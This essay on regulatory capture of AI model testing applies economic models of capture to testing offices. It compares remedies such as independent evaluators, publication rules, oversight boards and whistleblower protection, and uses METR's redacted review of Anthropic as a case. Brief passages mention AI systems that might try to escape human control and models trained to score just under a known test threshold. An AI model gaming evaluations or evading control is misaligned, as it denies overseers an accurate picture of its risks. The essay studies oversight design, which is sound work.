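Waiting periods for former officials address only one channel of influence. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, offers an explanation of what makes capture worth attempting, which helps in comparing waiting periods with other designs.

### Why an agency might hide what it knows

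In Laffont and Tirole's model, a legislature pays a firm to supply something but can't see how efficient the firm is. An efficient firm can pretend its costs are high and keep the extra payment as profit. The legislature therefore employs an agency, which sometimes finds out how efficient the firm is. The agency can't fake evidence, but it can pretend that it found nothing. The firm then keeps its extra profit, so it would pay the agency anything up to that amount to stay silent.

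Firms rarely give officials cash. They offer future jobs or an easy working relationship, and much of the value is lost in the transfer. If the firm gains G from the agency's silence and a share k of that gain reaches the officials, the legislature can remove the incentive to hide findings by offering the agency a reward of at least kG for reporting them.

Few governments pay a bonus for bad news, so a more realistic version adds the risk of getting caught. If the chance of exposure is p, and exposure costs the officials L, hiding doesn't pay when:

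kG ≤ s + pL

Suppose, using purely illustrative numbers, that a testing office finds a serious fault in an AI model, and the developer would gain $100 million if the office kept quiet and the launch went ahead on time. If 2% of that can reach the officials as better career prospects, silence is worth $2 million to them. They get no bonus for reporting the fault. There is a 10% chance that somebody exposes them, which would cost them $5 million in lost earnings and reputation, so the expected penalty is $500,000. The officials can therefore expect to be $1.5 million better off if they hide the fault.

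A reform could close this gap by cutting the developer's gain to $25 million, cutting the officials' share of it to 0.5%, or raising the chance of exposure to 40%.

In Laffont and Tirole's model, a legislature's best response to the risk of capture is to reduce the stakes by letting firms keep less of any savings they make. Firms then have less to hide, but also less reason to save. An AI testing office could lower the stakes by restricting one feature or group of customers after a bad result, instead of delaying the whole release. Developers would then have less reason to fix faults before the test.

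They also found that an interest group has more power when it benefits from the legislature's ignorance, because the main favor an agency can do for the group is to hide evidence. This should worry anyone who relies on tests of AI models, because developers know much more about the models than legislators do.

The condition covers only officials who hide things on purpose. Officials who have adopted a company's outlook may sincerely believe that a fault is minor, and a bigger penalty won't change their minds. AI test results are also often ambiguous, so an official can hide a problem by describing the result mildly, and there may then be nothing to expose.

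### When the agency makes the threat

Laffont and Tirole did not model an agency that pressures a firm, so what follows is an extension of their work. Suppose an agency privately tells a company to change a product and threatens to harm it if it refuses. Giving in costs the company C. The company could instead refuse and expose the threat, which costs E in legal fees and lost goodwill. There is a chance r that a court, Congress or public anger then stops the agency. If nothing stops it, the company suffers the full harm, H. Exposing the threat is the better choice when:

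(1 − r)H + E < C

Again with illustrative numbers, say a company would lose $40 million by giving in to an agency's threat and $20 million by going public, and the threatened harm is $200 million. If the company has a 50% chance of being protected from that harm, going public would cost it $120 million on average, so it gives in. It would go public only if the chance of protection were above 90%. But if the agency could do less than $40 million of harm, a 50% chance would be enough.

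Anthropic publicly refused Hegseth's demand even though it stood to lose far more than this. It presumably valued its limits for reasons other than money, and it could afford the lawyers who won an injunction within three weeks.

A company that gives in to a threat has little reason to mention it. An official who has hidden a fault will also keep quiet, and so will the developer that benefited. In both directions, the public depends on someone else knowing what happened and being able to reveal it.

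The table shows which direction each of the main designs blocks and what new risk it can create.

| Design | Blocks mainly | May open |
|---|---|---|
| Separating testing from buying and promotion | Capture by agencies | A small office that relies on companies for facts |
| Written criteria, reasons and court review | Both | Lobbying over the wording; models trained to score just under a known threshold |
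| Publication by default | Both | Help for attackers; less voluntary sharing by companies |
| Several evaluators and a public-interest group | Both | Capture of the evaluators or the group |
| Secure funding and competitive pay | Capture by companies | An office that Congress finds harder to correct |
| Waiting periods | Capture by companies | Fewer expert recruits, so more reliance on security agencies |
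| Cleared reviewers and inspectors general | Capture by agencies | Reviewers who share the agencies' outlook |
| Whistleblower protection | Both | Leaks of real secrets; false accusations |

### Taking testing away from the buyer

An agency that buys AI models, promotes them or uses them to break into networks has a stake in their test results. Giving the tests to a body without those roles avoids this conflict. Congress separated the roles for nuclear power in 1974, which ended the legal conflict of interest but didn't make the new regulator consistently strict. The June 2026 order on frontier models did the opposite and gave the NSA the central role.

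*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Mingyan Liu, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes two changes to the order. The first addresses the NSA director's double role of setting the standard for covered frontier models and applying it, which leaves no outside expert to catch a mistake. Liu wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are research organizations that work for the government under long-term agreements. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, much as they do under FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services.

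AI companies would find these centers hard to capture. The centers' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, which keeps down the cost of the extra step.

But the same centers depend on the Defense Department. The Federation of American Scientists counts their working relationships with the agencies as an advantage, and those relationships probably do speed up the work. A center that needs the department to renew its contract has less reason to report that the NSA set a threshold to suit its own operations. The proposal would therefore work better against honest mistakes than against deliberate steering. If at least one assessor got its money and access from Congress or NIST, it would be freer to object.

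A fully civilian tester, by contrast, will know less about hacking than the NSA does and may have to rely on developers' claims, as the FAA relied on Boeing's. One solution is to let the NSA supply expertise and test material while a civilian office decides the result. A similar arrangement between NIST and the NSA for cryptography failed because NIST couldn't judge what the NSA gave it. The civilian office therefore needs enough experts of its own to evaluate what the NSA provides and reject it if necessary.

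### Written criteria, reasons and publication

Liu's second proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for "trusted partners" based on an organization's function, after consulting the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. A power utility, for example, might qualify because many people rely on the equipment it runs. If officials turned a utility down, it could then ask why, and they would need to explain any odd choice of partner. This seems the easiest of the proposals to justify, because it would make favoritism much harder to hide and would reveal nothing about the classified benchmark.

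Requiring an agency to give written reasons can restrain it even after it has acted. In the Anthropic dispute, the law required the Pentagon to justify its designation in writing, which let Judge Lin see that the justification came after the decision. But the D.C. Circuit, applying a different law, upheld the exclusion. Court review therefore restrains an agency much less when the statute is broad or the judges defer to the government on security.

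Because the June order creates no enforceable rights, a company whose review drags on would struggle to challenge the delay. Congress could change that by setting a deadline, requiring reasons for an extension and naming a court to hear appeals. Large developers would lobby hard over the details and be better able to sue than small ones. But they already have private access to the officials who apply the unpublished rules, so open lobbying over a statute would probably be an improvement.

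Publication by default would go further. A testing office would release each result unless a named official wrote down a reason not to, and the secrecy would end on a set date unless somebody renewed it. This would make it more likely that a lenient office or a meddling agency is exposed. UK AISI comes closest to this, although no law seems to require it to publish. Nobody has had to explain publicly why CAISI has not published results on American models.

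Companies may, however, hand over less if they expect the results to be published. If testing is voluntary, a strict publication rule could leave the most open office with the fewest models to test. A duty to publish therefore works best together with a duty to submit models.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For now, outsiders who want to see inside an AI company mostly need its permission. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, would have "employee-like access", which is unusually broad. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it would let evaluators see the information and report their conclusions. It also set standards for evaluators, such as not holding equity in the company they evaluate.

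METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyze the data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. Faster progress leaves testers and legislators less time to respond.

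Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

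Anthropic's reason may well be sincere, because details that help rivals build powerful models faster could make everyone less safe. But a company that only wanted to protect its commercial lead would give the same reason, and readers can't tell how many of the redactions served each purpose.

The arrangement doesn't seem to have made METR lenient. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic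 veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access, joining Anthropic in a pilot assessment in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

An outsider with access can also compare what a company tells the public with what it tells its own staff. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its public August report that its research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The difference is small, but nobody without the private version could have noticed it.

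So access by consent can produce real criticism. But Anthropic decided which reviewers got access and what they could publish, and it will decide whether they get access again. A developer with something worse to hide could invite nobody. METR's good record therefore doesn't show much about companies or projects that no outsider has examined.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to rely on evaluators' private judgment, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. This problem would remain even if every evaluator were honest. An accountant's opinion is useful even when the public can't see the books, because accountants follow shared rules that AI evaluators don't yet have. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts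 might have drawn different conclusions.

Congress could subpoena Anthropic for the evidence, a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Mowshowitz (2026) supports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A subpoena would work once but would be a clumsy way to supervise a company all year. A more lasting remedy would be a neutral reviewer who checks each redaction against its stated reason and sets a date for it to expire.

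Evaluators should also be able to reveal who asked for a redaction. If a security agency told a developer to remove a passage, the public could at least learn that the government was responsible. Otherwise an agency could use the company's redaction rights to hide its own requests.

### A third party with full access

In 1991, the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed giving an outsider a permanent role in regulation. Their article, *Tripartism*, argues that frequent contact and room for discretion help officials and companies cooperate, which often works better than fighting over every breach. The same conditions make it easy to trade favors. Rotating staff, limiting discretion and giving one agency several industries to oversee are among the usual remedies. They reduce capture but make cooperation harder.

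Ayres and Braithwaite propose bringing in a public-interest group. The group gets all the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations with the company, and the same power to take the company to court. The regulator can still be flexible, but it can't do the company a favor unless the group stays silent. They would still allow some kinds of capture, because some leniency may be good for the public, for example if overlooking small breaches persuades a company to fix large ones.

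This design could also act as a check on agencies. An outside cryptographer with full access to NIST's files in 2005 would have read that the NSA had blocked the safer way of choosing the point Q, and would have had no reason to keep quiet. A civil liberties group with access to the reviews under the June order could ask whether the NSA reports the flaws it finds to the people who can fix them.

However, interest groups have their own interests. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite don't take the influence of such groups seriously enough, and that giving them regulatory powers is unlikely to serve the general welfare. The objection has some force in AI policy, where a few donors with stakes in AI companies have paid for much of the outside expertise. A group that cares mainly about privacy could also undervalue defense. As a safeguard, Ayres and Braithwaite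 would let groups compete for the regulatory role, so that a captured group can lose it to a rival.

Security clearances are a bigger obstacle. If the NSA or the Pentagon decides who gets one, it can choose its own critic by approving a friendly group and delaying the others. Congress would have to give that decision to another body, with clear grounds for refusal and a right of appeal. No government seems to have tried full tripartism for frontier AI, so the case for it rests on theory and examples from other industries.

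Several independent evaluators would achieve part of the same effect. In the first example above, hiding the fault stopped being worthwhile once the chance of exposure reached 40%. Three evaluators who each had an independent one-in-six chance of revealing the fault would together have about a 42% chance of exposing it. Anthropic already works with METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but it chose all three. If it can redact what each of them writes, their chances of revealing a fault aren't independent, and adding evaluators helps much less.

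### Budgets, pay and waiting periods

A testing office that pays well can hire people who understand what a developer shows them. Its staff also have more to lose if somebody catches them hiding a fault. A larger budget probably explains part of UK AISI's lead over CAISI in finding vulnerabilities. A well-funded office can also do more without borrowing experts from a security agency.

Secure funding may not protect an office from politicians who want to cut its budget because they dislike its findings. Congress arranged for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to get its money from the Federal Reserve instead of a yearly appropriation. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no new money for the coming quarter, and in July Congress nearly halved the maximum it could draw. For CAISI, even a guaranteed budget would be of little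 use if the White House could still tell its director not to publish.

Waiting periods aim to reduce the share of a company's gain that can reach an official. Current US law rarely stops former officials from taking company jobs. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) finds that making the restriction depend on what the official reported is usually more efficient than banning such jobs outright for a few years. In the paper's model, a company may prefer offering jobs to paying bribes because everyone can see it hire lenient officials, which makes its promise of a job believable. A conditional rule could weaken that promise by letting an official who reported a serious fault take the job while making one who cleared the AI model wait.

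If applied crudely, this rule would tempt officials to exaggerate faults to stay employable. It would also require a record of who recommended what, but reviews under the June order are mostly secret. An independent ethics officer with access to that record could apply the rule without making the record public.

Companies could take a similar precaution against agencies. A former NSA official who joins a developer could stay out of its decisions on NSA requests for a year or two, but still teach colleagues how spies work.

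### Inspectors general and the privacy board

Some decisions have to stay secret, so somebody with a clearance has to check them on the public's behalf. Inspectors general do this inside US agencies. The transportation inspector general's work on the 737 MAX shows how useful they can be, though most of it came after the crashes. But in January 2025, President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without the notice to Congress that the law requires. A federal judge later found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. *The Anti-Corruption Tracker* (Schulkin, Markopoulos and Nir, 2026) documents the wider weakening of oversight within the executive branch.

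The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is the closest existing model for an outside body with clearance to review security agencies. Congress created it after the September 11 attacks to check that counterterrorism programs respect privacy and civil liberties. Its five members can see classified records. In 2014 the board concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records had no viable legal basis, and Congress ended the program the next year. However, the board took up the program only after Edward Snowden had revealed it.

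In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members. One had two days left in her term and did not sue. Another seat was already vacant, which left one Republican appointee and no quorum, according to an Associated Press story reposted by FIPA, a Canadian privacy group. Without a quorum the board can't issue official reports or start new investigations. Travis LeBlanc, one of the removed members, told Just Security that this could expose US citizens to excessive surveillance. He also pointed to European concerns, since an agreement on moving personal data to the United States relied substantially on the board's independent reporting.

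LeBlanc and another former member, Edward Felten, sued. Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them in May 2025, reasoning that members the president could fire at will would be "beholden to the very authority" they oversee (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). In July the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his order while the government appealed. Two of the three judges, Katsas and Rao, later formed the majority against Anthropic. The court then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court dealt with a similar dispute over the Federal Trade Commission (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). On November 13, 2026, James was still urging the judges to protect the board (2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*).

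The board was designed to resist the agencies it reviewed but had little protection from the president. The statute did not expressly limit the reasons for firing members, so Walton had to infer a limit from the board's purpose. In creating a similar board for AI, Congress could state the limit, although the provision might not survive a constitutional challenge. Congress could also let a single remaining member publish findings, so that removing the others would not stop the board from reporting. The new board's mandate would need to extend beyond counterterrorism to cover the testing and military use of AI models.

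Congress could also give the work to the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president can't fire. It already audits the Pentagon's weapons programs. Its staff would need clearances and more AI expertise, and intelligence agencies have often resisted its requests for information.

### Whistleblowers and the bills before Congress

Whistleblower protection costs less than a new agency because it relies on people who already know what happened. Several of Boeing's authorized representatives knew about the test pilot's slow response to MCAS but apparently didn't tell the FAA. A duty to report, with protection from retaliation, might have led them to tell the FAA before either crash.

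Protection could also help in the other direction, when an agency asks an AI company for an improper change to a model. An engineer at the company may be the first to learn of the request, but if it is classified, the engineer can safely tell only somebody who has a clearance and legal authority to hear it. An inspector general whom the president can fire offers little reassurance. *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Senate confirmed new leaders for several oversight agencies that the administration had downsized or otherwise weakened. The new leaders will help only if they are willing to pursue complaints against the government that appointed them.

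The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, would forbid AI companies from retaliating against staff who report violations of federal law or serious dangers to the public. This should make companies that hide faults more likely to be exposed. The bill might not protect an engineer who reports pressure from an agency, because a secret request can be lawful and endanger no one. To fill that gap, the bill could also protect staff who tell a cleared congressional committee about undisclosed government requests to change a commercial product.

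The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that would write CAISI into law and raise its funding, deals mainly with capture by companies. It would give the office more experts and make it harder to abolish, but it would do little to stop the White House from suppressing a result. A fixed term for the director and a duty to publish results, with narrow exceptions, would help more than the extra money.

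The Pentagon wants Congress to use the annual defense bill to loosen the limits on lobbying by retired officers. Congress could therefore strengthen civilian testing while making it easier for AI companies to gain access to the military by hiring those officers.

### Secrecy and staffing bans

Classification and staffing bans are attractive because each blocks one direction of capture quite well. Both can make the other direction worse.

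Classifying a benchmark stops developers from training models to score just below the threshold. It also stops outsiders from checking whether the agency chose the threshold for its own convenience or applied it more leniently to a favored company. Large developers will still learn a good deal about the benchmark through cleared staff and private meetings, while smaller rivals learn nothing. Secrecy can therefore increase the influence of the companies it was supposed to keep in check.

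NIST's open competitions avoided this problem in cryptography because a good cipher stays safe even when everyone knows how it works. A test for AI models, by contrast, loses much of its value once developers can train on the questions. But an office can publish questions after it stops using them and let outsiders judge whether they measured anything useful. The rules about deadlines, appeals and access don't need the same protection as the questions, and they contain most of what outsiders would need to detect favoritism.

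Barring former company employees from a testing office has a similar side effect. Suppose an office staffed by former AI company researchers finds 80% of serious faults but keeps quiet about a quarter of those, so it reports 60% of the total. An office that bars such people might report everything it finds but find only 40%. The public would learn about fewer faults from the second office, even though it is more honest. Its lower detection rate would also give officials a reason to hand the work to the NSA.

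Recusal usually works better than a ban on hiring from AI developers. A former Anthropic researcher can test OpenAI's models while a colleague from OpenAI tests Anthropic's, and both can sell their shares before they start. They may still sympathize with the industry as a whole, so the office also needs some senior people who have never worked for a developer. A ban still makes sense for the few officials who decide whether a release can go ahead, because they need sound judgment more than recent experience building models.
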